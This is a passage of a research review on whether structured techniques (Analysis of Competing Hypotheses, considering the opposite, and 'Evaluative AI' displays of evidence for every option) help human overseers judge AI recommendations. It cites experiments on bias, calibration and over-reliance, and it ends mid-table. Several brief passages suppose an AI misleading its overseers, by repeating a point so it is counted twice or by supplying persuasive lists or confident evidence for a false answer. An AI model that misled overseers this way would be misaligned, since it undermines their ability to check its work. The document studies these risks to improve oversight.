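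The cause of the explosion remains unknown, so the experiment couldn't measure who was right. It measured whether people's beliefs after one round affected how they rated the evidence in the next. If people who already favoured sabotage also saw more support for it in the new evidence, their earlier beliefs and new ratings would be correlated.

They were, and the correlation was only slightly lower with ACH (0.28) than without it (0.36), a difference that could be due to chance. But half of the participants had worked in intelligence, and the results differed by experience. Among those with no experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts, who were less biased without ACH, it rose from 0.18 without ACH to 0.30 with it, though this difference could also be due to chance.

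The bias came mostly from people giving supporting evidence more weight when it supported something they already believed. They rarely took evidence against their favourite hypothesis as evidence for it. ACH also affected how people misread irrelevant evidence. Without ACH, they made 78 such mistakes, and in 61 of them they took the evidence as supporting a hypothesis. With ACH, they made 101, split about equally between taking the evidence as supporting a hypothesis and taking it as contradicting one.

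The finding about novices is weak evidence, because it compares seven people with five and the statistical test treats each person's nine observations as if they were independent. Cheikes and colleagues hadn't planned to compare novices with analysts, and say they were lucky to have both. ACH also didn't clearly help people give up their first answer. Ramming still had the most points at the end, both among people who used ACH and among those who didn't. Friction gained 9 points among those using ACH and lost 2 among the others, but individuals varied so much that this difference means little.

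### Evidence that repeats itself, and evidence that says nothing

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested ACH against a method based on Bayes' rule. People playing the part of analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than those of a group that didn't use ACH. Averages of people's answers were also more accurate before ACH than after, and the difference grew as more people's answers were averaged.

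ACH users in this experiment also tended to rate two perfectly correlated items of evidence as if they were independent, which counts the same evidence twice. Anyone who knew the first item learned nothing from the second. Suppose each item alone is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival. If the starting odds are even, the pair should raise them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Counting both items raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

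Making the overlap more obvious made the double counting worse. In a later paper, Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH encourages people to copy repeating patterns, giving the same ratings to rows that look alike. If an AI made the same point twice in different words, an overseer filling in a table could easily count it as two pieces of evidence.

That later paper, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), describes an experiment meant to be more realistic. The researchers recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge six graffiti cases. In each, the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, which rated one of these as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants. Each report came with a letter for the informant's reliability and a number for the report's credibility,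 under a system that NATO uses. The best rating, A1, means "completely reliable" and "completely credible". F3 means that nobody can judge the informant's reliability and that the report is "possibly true".

These cases have no right answer, so the researchers checked people against their own beliefs. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Bayes' rule then showed what those numbers implied. Take someone for whom "likely" means 75%, an F3 report is 55% likely to be accurate and an A1 report 95%. In one case, the background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says gang member:

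- The background check gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of street artist.
- The F3 informant multiplies them by 55/45, which makes them about 3.7 to 1.
- The A1 informant divides them by 95/5, or 19, which leaves odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of gang member, a probability of 84%.

ACH did not bring people's judgments closer to what Bayes' rule gave when applied to their own numbers. With or without ACH, they favored the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule about 65% of the time. Both groups also changed their minds too little. After the researchers corrected the totals, people's probabilities averaged 13 points from 50–50, compared with the 33 points implied by their own numbers.

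People were also slightly less consistent when they used ACH. The six cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" had swapped places, so the answers should have been mirror images. They were off by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

In both groups the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, which according to support theory shouldn't happen with only two hypotheses. The average total was 113% in the cases with the weakest evidence and 121% in those with the strongest. Karvetski and Mandel conclude that more support for either hypothesis makes both seem more likely. So an overseer might be overconfident about two rival answers at once because the argument for each is impressive.

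ACH users also misjudged claims that were as likely to be false as true. Such claims should not change the odds, but users tended to rate each one as supporting the hypothesis it named. The researchers estimated that these claims had about a third of the effect of claims that were certain to be true. At that rate, three of them supporting one hypothesis could cancel out one certain claim supporting another. The control group gave no ratings of this kind, so people may make the same mistake without ACH.

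Training can help with some of these problems. Participants' final verdicts agreed with their own probabilities only 74% of the time, whether or not they used ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that real analysts have shown the same inconsistency. In an earlier experiment, 53% of analysts chose, on all eight problems, the option they had called more probable, and this rose to 83% after a short lesson using tree diagrams. The diagrams divide an imaginary population into groups, so anyone who reasons from them includes the base rates. Out of 1,000 people in Zuma, for instance, 300 are Conda, 270 of them under 40, and 50 are Acanda, 5 of them under 40.

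### The favourable verdicts

Some writers have judged ACH much more favorably. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 experiment by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues call the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of the experiment's two problems. Success on one problem is some evidence for ACH, but not enough to justify training whole agencies in it.

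A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart went further, concluding that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this, and they seem to be right, because the evidence at the time was weak. In one experiment, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH, so there was no comparison group. Another, with 27 junior engineers, compared ACH with two techniques whose main purpose isn't testing hypotheses, and ACH didn't consistently outperform them. The Iowa experiment had found a benefit only for novices.

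The evidence against ACH was no stronger at that point. Mandel and colleagues mention an unreviewed experiment from 2014 in which the people who didn't use ACH were the most accurate, but they decline to rely on it because its author gave too few details. The case against ACH rests mainly on later experiments. Besides those above, Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 test based on an intelligence scenario, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. Mandel took part in most of this later work, though not in the 2019 test, so more results from other groups would be reassuring.

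Researchers have also tried to improve ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 students used either ordinary ACH or a version with added prompts to state their premises and consider critical questions. Students using the new version searched more thoroughly and stated their assumptions more explicitly. It is unclear whether their conclusions were also more accurate.

### Are the tests too artificial?

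Supporters of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence work is very different from Zuma. Analysts seldom have exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses or a prisoner who can't lie. Both papers on the British trial concede this, but argue that real problems are harder and see no reason why a method that doesn't help with an easy problem should help with a hard one. The graffiti experiment supports this argument somewhat, because ACH was no more useful when the evidence was verbal and unreliable.

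That reply is more convincing for some parts of ACH than for others. The scoring rule had a fair test, since vaguer evidence is unlikely to make crude arithmetic more accurate. But Heuer also meant the table to help people who have more evidence than they can keep in mind or who might overlook a hypothesis. The Zuma problem supplied all four hypotheses and only 12 facts, and the graffiti cases had two hypotheses and three items of evidence, so neither gave the table much chance to help with this. The Iowa case, with its 60 items, did, but nobody knows what caused the explosion, so the analysts' conclusions can't be checked for accuracy.

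The British trial also didn't compare ACH with looking at only one hypothesis. The untrained analysts had instructions to consider all the tribes, and most of them drew their own tables. The trial is therefore better evidence against ACH's particular ratings and scoring than against the broader idea of comparing rival answers.

Those analysts also started with no favourite answer, since they knew nothing about the captured man and no adviser had told them that he was a Dengo. An overseer who has just read an AI's confident recommendation is in a different position, perhaps closer to that of the novices in the Iowa experiment, who had already formed an opinion when they saw the contrary evidence. Those novices are the only people in these experiments whose confirmation bias ACH clearly seemed to reduce, and there were only 12 of them.

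## Does considering the opposite conclusion correct people's judgment?

The British analysts in the Zuma trial did not start out favouring an answer. Psychologists have also asked people who already lean towards one answer to think about why it might be wrong. This usually weakens their attachment to the answer, but it can do so even when the answer is right.

### Asking for fairness is not enough

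In the best-known experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to evaluate, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People on each side tend to find the study that agrees with them better conducted and more convincing. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

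The more specific instruction corrected much more of the bias than the plea for fairness, which had little effect. A parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality had a similar result.

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along, shows a similar pattern. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. Asking them to write down how they would have explained an outcome that didn't happen reduced it greatly. People who hear a general warning may well believe they are already being fair, whereas these exercises give them a specific task.

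The instruction in the capital punishment experiment contained no argument for the other side. An overseer could follow the same instruction without any new display by asking, "Would I accept this reasoning if the AI had used it to defend the other answer?"

### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues tested whether people become less overconfident when they write down reasons. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten scored questions, people chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers.

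Without the reasons, people were right 63% of the time but were 72% confident on average. With the reasons, they were right 67% of the time and 70% confident on average. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.209. The small rise in correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in overconfidence probably wasn't.

In a follow-up experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table shows the results of both experiments. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right, so lower is better.

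| What people wrote | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 9.1 and 2.8 points | 0.022 and 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

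When people wrote a reason for their own answer, their calibration hardly changed, presumably because they were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against their answer improved their calibration. The improvement from writing one of each was not statistically significant, which surprised the researchers. They noticed that in this group the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for.

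That result matters here because a display with one argument for each answer resembles the last row of the table. Calibration error fell by the same 0.006 in both groups, so the result doesn't show that two-sided reasons are worse than one-sided ones. But Koriat and colleagues then asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve either. There is better evidence for a thorough list of reasons than for a brief one.

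People also seemed to ignore much of what they had written. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the answer they chose, but 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the answer they rejected. Having to find opposing reasons apparently made people less confident in general, but stronger opposing reasons didn't lower their confidence more.

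Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few remedies for overconfidence that work may do so only by hinting that people should change their probabilities. Overconfident people will then look better calibrated even if they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong, an ability an overseer needs. Koriat and colleagues measured something close to this ability, called *resolution*, which is higher when people give higher probabilities to the answers they get right. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 when people listed all their reasons, but this could be due to chance.

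### Arguing against a number

An AI's advice is sometimes a number, such as a price or a risk. People's estimates tend to move towards any number they have just considered, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Offering people a prize for accuracy doesn't prevent anchoring, and neither does warning them about it.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested a remedy on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to each expert's workplace and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told others about 5,000 marks. He then asked for the expert's own estimate. Before half of the experts answered, he added that a friend thought the 2,800 figure was too low, or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked for arguments against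 the figure he had given.

| | Heard 2,800 marks | Heard 5,000 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the figure cut its effect by two-thirds, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 15 experts. The experts who gave arguments had also heard the friend's opinion, which could have influenced them by itself.

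In their next experiment, the researchers asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated as a candidate. The students first considered a figure of 20% or 80%, which they believed the researchers had picked at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

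Arguing for an outcome moved students' estimates towards it. Students who argued that the event would happen gave estimates about one standard deviation higher than those who argued that it wouldn't. The difference between students who had seen the 80% figure and those who had seen the 20% figure was only about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Students who had seen 80% and then argued for a high probability gave even higher estimates.

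Considering the opposite pushes an estimate in the other direction whether or not it was wrong. This helps if the estimate was too high or too low and does harm if it was about right. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people may spoil an accurate judgment by correcting for an influence that doesn't exist.

### Any plausible alternative

The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, built on the finding that explaining how something could be true makes it seem more likely, even when people know it is hypothetical. They gave 307 students information about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each one's answers to questions about taking risks. Some students explained one of three possibilities: why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking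 might make no difference. Others explained two of these in turn. Everyone then estimated the correlation between taking risks and success.

Students who explained nothing estimated the correlation at 0.32 on average. The average was 0.65 among those who explained only why risk-takers might be better, and −0.17 among those who explained only why risk-takers might be worse. Students who explained any two possibilities, in either order, gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33. They were about as confident as everyone else, so confusion doesn't explain their middling estimates.

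Hirt and Markman call these judgments debiased, but they weren't accurate. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the information showed no relationship. The second explanation cancelled the effect of the first and returned students to what they would have believed without either. That could help an overseer who starts with a sensible view, but one who knows nothing about the subject has no such view to return to.

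Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments used an upcoming football match between two invented schools. Students who explained how Medway could win easily became more confident in Medway. If they then explained how Medway could win narrowly, much of that extra confidence disappeared, even though both stories had the same winner and the facts the students remembered still favoured Medway. The researchers think a second scenario reminds people that the future is uncertain, and that people then imagine further outcomes themselves.

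But the alternative has to be plausible. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, asked basketball fans to explain how the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Fans who then explained how the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, might win instead became less sure of Portland. Fans who had to explain a win for the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently bad team, became more sure of Portland than if they had considered no rival. This repeated a 1995 finding that an implausible rival did not help.

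The Lakers exercise also worked much better on some people than on others, and hardly affected those who strongly preferred order and predictability. If the same is true of overseers, an average improvement could hide a group who keep accepting the AI's first answer.

### Why asking for more reasons can backfire

Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in a review that considering other explanations for an event can reduce hindsight bias. But the number of alternatives matters. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas and list either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who had to list ten became more biased, even though they had spent longer thinking about other outcomes.

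The likely explanation is that people treat the ease of thinking of something as evidence. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked people to recall times when they had behaved assertively. Those asked for 12 examples later rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. They had struggled to find that many, and they seem to have concluded that they couldn't be very assertive. Von Helversen and colleagues (2008) list similar findings on subjects ranging from childhood memories to health risks.

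If you can't think of any reason why you might be wrong, you may well be right. But almost anyone would have trouble listing ten alternatives, whether or not they were right, so it is a mistake to treat that difficulty as evidence for your conclusion.

The same explanation accounts for why Koriat and colleagues could ask volunteers for every reason they could think of without the request backfiring. The volunteers could stop when they ran out of ideas, and they listed only about three reasons per question. A checklist for overseers should therefore ask for one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, rather than a large number.

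Wänke and colleagues (1997) studied people's opinions of BMW and Mercedes cars when reasons for preferring one of them were easy or difficult to find. People who only imagined that finding reasons would be difficult reacted much like those who had tried to find them. A prompt to "think of ten reasons this could be wrong" might therefore make an overseer trust the AI more, even if they skip the exercise.

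### Can people learn the habit?

An instruction helps only while someone is there to give it, so researchers have also tried training. Koriat and colleagues describe an earlier course in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It didn't carry over to tasks with different content, so people may have learned only to report lower confidence on that kind of question.

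More recent training has used computer games that teach players about several biases. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session produced large, lasting improvements in the laboratory. However, the skill might not transfer to real work, or people may have done better because they knew the researchers were testing them for bias.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tried to answer both objections. Graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested confirmation bias. Students who had already played the training game were less likely than those who played it afterwards to choose the inferior solution that fitted the case's initial hypothesis.

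This is encouraging, because nothing in the case reminded students to look for bias. But the timing depended on their course schedules, so the comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. The game also combined explanations, practice and feedback, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from considering alternatives.

Hirt and colleagues found some transfer from a much simpler exercise. Some of the basketball fans first named either two or eight plausible rivals for a football title or for best television sitcom, and then judged Portland's chances. Among fans who didn't have a strong need for order, those who had named two rivals gave Portland a lower chance than those who had named eight. However, the fans made the basketball prediction right after the exercise, so the habit may not have lasted.

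### Reasons that someone else supplies

In nearly all of these experiments, people had to come up with the alternative themselves, whereas an AI that presents competing hypotheses supplies it for them.

Wänke, Bless and Biller (1996), in *Subjective Experience Versus Content of Information in the Construction of Attitude Judgments*, compared writing arguments with reading them. People who wrote three arguments for or against a proposal found it easy, and their opinions afterwards matched their arguments, while those who wrote seven found it hard, and their opinions did not match. People who only read these arguments found seven more persuasive than three.

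The backfire should therefore be less of a problem when an AI supplies the reasons, because the reader doesn't have to struggle to find them. But the experiment measured opinions on questions with no right answer. It shows that longer lists persuade readers more easily, which is worrying if the AI can produce a long list for a false answer.

Giving overseers reasons has a clear advantage when they know too little to think of any themselves. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people they had asked for a reason against their own answer, because those people wrote only or mostly reasons in its favour. A reviewer who knows no Lojban would find the task even harder, since they would have no relevant knowledge to recall. Thinking of their own reasons can remind people of knowledge they had neglected. An AI can give them facts they never knew, though they may not be able to check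 them.

People who search for their own reasons against a conclusion learn something from how hard the reasons are to find. In a study by Mussweiler and colleagues, German car experts who heard a price of 5,000 marks thought of an average of 2.7 arguments against it, while those who heard 2,800 thought of only 1.3. The researchers suggest that the lower price seemed more reasonable, and it was close to the experts' average estimate of about 3,000. If an AI had given each expert three polished arguments against the price they heard, the experts would have lost that clue about how reasonable it was.

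## Do people decide better with evidence for every option than with a recommendation?

Sometimes they do. Miller's Evaluative AI gives overseers evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In two experiments, people who used it followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. In two others, it made no clear difference to accuracy, and people took longer to decide.

### Why drop the recommendation?

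Miller imagines two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence will do the same for any alternative you name, but almost never offers an opinion. In a poll at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most AI advisers work like Bluster. The poll measured only preference, and the friend people prefer may not be the one who would improve their decisions.

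Miller's main argument is based on how experts think. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein, experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely answers, then examine these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence both for and against each answer. When an AI recommends a diagnosis, a doctor who was asking what explains the patient's symptoms must also ask what explains the AI's diagnosis and whether its reasoning is sound. The doctor can easily decide that the diagnosis seems sensible without properly examining what explains the symptoms.

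Explanations don't necessarily help. They usually give the AI's reasons for choosing one diagnosis and rejecting the others, so a doctor who suspects that another diagnosis is right gets no reasons in its favour. Miller also cites experiments in which people became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

He doesn't ask people to distrust their intuition, and he cites a study which found that doctors diagnosing stomach and bowel disorders did better by intuition than by systematically testing hypotheses. An Evaluative AI tool is supposed to let the doctor start with a hunch and then help check it. This makes it less demanding than ACH, in which the analyst must fill in every column. But it also lets a doctor look up their favourite diagnosis and stop there, although they would at least see the evidence against it.

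Recent evidence supports the claim that recommendations fix people's attention on the recommended option. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This is a reason to hold the recommendation back, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that evidence for every option is the best replacement.

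### Putting a number on each fact

To build such a tool, a designer has to decide what counts as evidence and how much. Le and colleagues used the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times as probable a fact is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by that ratio, so taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

log odds after learning the fact = log odds before + weight of evidence.

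Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have an excellent kitchen, compared with 20% of other houses. An excellent kitchen then has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in favour of a high price.

If a third of all houses are high-priced, the starting odds are 1 to 2, and their logarithm is −0.69. Adding 1.10 gives 0.41, which means odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. Suppose the house is also old, and that 30% of high-priced houses and 45% of the rest are old. The weight of that fact is ln(0.30/0.45), about −0.41, which brings the total to zero and the probability to 50%.

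The screen shows these two facts as a long bar for a high price and a shorter bar against it. The bars favour a high price, but they leave out the base rate, which makes the true odds even. An overseer has to remember the base rate, just as an analyst using ACH does.

Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent under each hypothesis, as does the Bayesian calculation for the four tribes. If exactly the houses with an excellent kitchen have an excellent finish, adding 1.1 for each counts the same evidence twice.

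A designer can avoid this by calculating the weight of the finish only among houses with an excellent kitchen, where it is zero. But if the tool counts the finish first, the finish gets the full 1.1 and the kitchen gets zero. When facts overlap, there is no single right way to divide the weight between them, although the total is the same in either order.

### Letting facts bear on each other

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the sum with a network of arguments. In its medical example, symptoms and test results support or count against diagnoses, and diagnoses support or count against treatments. One piece of evidence can also undermine another, which a list of bars can't show.

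Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula then works up from the evidence, strengthening arguments that have strong supporters and weakening those that have strong attackers. In the example, every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. A doctor who distrusts a test result can lower its weight and see whether the ranking changes.

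Yin and colleagues list rules that a ranking method should satisfy. For instance, extra evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas satisfy these rules, but it is unclear whether any of them prevents small changes in the evidence from reordering the list. Such reordering would matter in the example, where the slightest change could break the tie between two very different treatments.

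The proposal gives the overseer more to challenge, but its numbers are harder to interpret than weights of evidence. A weight of evidence of 1.1 means that a fact is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the alternatives. A strength of 0.40 has no such meaning, and a starting weight may stand for how severe or important a symptom is, or how confident someone is about it. The word "consistent" in ACH is similarly hard to interpret.

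Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences, not a decision, but an overseer who tends to fixate on recommendations could easily fixate on the top-ranked option too. The researchers haven't yet tested this on people.

### House prices

In the most favourable experiment, Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses and gave a likelihood for each price range. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price range it supported. A third group could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction.

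| | Prediction and its evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence for every option had the best Brier scores and took no longer than anyone else. Their improvement over the prediction group was statistically significant but modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

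Just hiding the prediction cut over-reliance from 74% to 54%, and adding evidence for the other price ranges lowered it by only one more point. But people who saw unlabelled evidence departed from the model in 41% of the cases where it was right, presumably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for. Showing evidence for every option reduced that to 24%.

So showing evidence for every option did more than make people suspicious. It also made them much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. People who saw evidence for every option agreed with the hidden prediction 76% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points.

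However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, and participants didn't know this. The format reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong.

The model was very uncertain about half of the houses it got wrong and half of those it got right. When it is uncertain, the evidence for two price ranges looks about equally strong, and an attentive reader can see that the case is close. In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing, and some of those given evidence for every option described the difficulty of choosing between two ranges with similar support. That group also used the model's evidence more often than the other groups did on 10 of the 12 houses.

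In the follow-up, the model was confidently wrong about one house. All its evidence for a medium price was positive, and it gave strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw the house chose medium, but the true price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. It is a basic limit of the design, because the evidence for every option comes from the same model. If the model is wrong about a house, its evidence for the right answer will probably be weak.

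### Where is the ship going?

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested a similar tool on maritime surveillance. An algorithm tracks a vessel's movements and estimates its destination. The researchers explain the method with a car that might be going to a supermarket, a gas station or a park. A right turn away from the shortest route to the park counts against the park. Passing the turning for the gas station counts against the gas station and for the supermarket.

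For each destination, the tool shows the observation at which the evidence in favour was strongest and the one at which that evidence fell most sharply, rather than every movement.

The 275 participants judged six scenarios. In each, they estimated which of three ports a vessel was heading for and decided whether to send the coast guard in case it was doing something illegal. One group saw the algorithm's probabilities for each destination, with explanations. Another saw only its top answer, with explanations. The third saw evidence for and against every destination but no answer. The algorithm was right half the time.

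Six scenarios and two decisions gave 12 comparisons of Brier scores. In three of the 12, people who saw evidence for every option did significantly better than people who saw probabilities, and they never did significantly worse. Compared with people who saw a single answer, they did better in four and worse in five.

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that giving people evidence for every option helps in complex scenarios. People chose the port better with a single answer in scenarios 1 to 3 and with the evidence in scenarios 4 to 6. The researchers had designed scenario 3 to be complex too, but decided afterwards that people had found it fairly easy. But if the algorithm happened to be right in the first three scenarios and wrong in the last three, any format that made people follow it less would produce the same pattern.

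The reliance results fit that explanation. When people judged the port, evidence for every option significantly reduced over-reliance compared with both other formats and significantly increased under-reliance. When they decided whether to send the coast guard, neither differed clearly between formats.

People with evidence for every option also worked faster than those who saw probabilities, who took about 15% longer. Alshehri and colleagues suspect this was because people weren't examining all the options and were using the evidence to confirm what they already thought. If so, the tool reinforced the habit that Miller wants it to break.

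People also rated the tool as less predictable than the other two, and they tended to find the explanations that came with a single answer more satisfying and complete. Prudence may therefore appeal to people less in use than in a thought experiment.

### Estimating incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time. The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool.

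Miller intends his approach for important decisions that people make rarely, so Kornowicz kept the number of cases small and offered a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In a trial run, people struggled to understand bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, so Kornowicz added a written description of the evidence.

Two of the five groups received the same evidence for and against a high income, without a recommendation. One saw it immediately, while the other had to click a button to see the evidence for each side. Kornowicz regards the version with buttons as the true test of Evaluative AI, because Miller wants people to choose what to examine.

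| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on screen | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups (overall test, p = 0.154), but all three groups given evidence were significantly slower than the other two. The groups rated the task as about equally demanding.

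The result for the buttons may be worse than "no difference" suggests. People with buttons had an average score not much better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Their average was also about three standard errors worse than that of people who saw only the recommendation, which would normally be a significant difference. But Kornowicz's test compared how people ranked across all five groups, not their average scores, and picking out the two most extreme groups afterwards is risky. Scores also varied most among people with buttons, so some very bad scores may have made their average worse. The buttons didn't visibly improve scores and may have worsened them.

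One reason could be that some people didn't use all the evidence. Of the 91 people given buttons to open the evidence, only 63% opened it for both sides in every round.

Afterwards, people described how they had made their estimates. Of those without AI help, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, and the average was 3.1 facts. Of those with buttons, 55% mentioned a fact, and the average was 1.6. Kornowicz thinks that people with buttons may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it never gave them an answer. Part of the drop could also have occurred because they could write about the AI instead.

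### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Comparing accuracy alone can miss a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates two things that accuracy mixes together. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one. The *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share to a position on the bell curve, then

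sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ].

One person might accept 50% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones, while another accepts 90% of the real themes and 50% of the false ones. If half the themes are real, both are right 70% of the time, and both have a sensitivity of 1.28. But the first person is more cautious, with a criterion of 0.64 compared with −0.64 for the second. If they were judging whether suspects were guilty, the second person would make five times as many false accusations.

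Some participants had no AI help. Others received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in Brier score or sensitivity. People without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

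The criterion did change when people got a recommendation. Without AI help it was a cautious 1.16. It fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the tool for exploring alternatives. When people explored the evidence without a recommendation, it fell by 0.09, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

This suggests that rival interpretations don't undo the influence of a recommendation if the overseer can still see it. But the data don't clearly separate the group that saw a recommendation from the group that didn't, which weakens the case for removing it. The fall was 0.19 with a recommendation and 0.09 without one, a difference of 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

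It is also debatable whether the shift was bad. If real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the ideal criterion is zero. People were far more cautious than that, and a recommendation moved them closer to zero. But greater caution makes sense in the forensic work that Benk and Miller have in mind, where a false match could implicate an innocent person.

### Why the results differ

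The four experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to blame any one of them for the conflicting results.

| | House prices | Ships | Incomes | Word themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
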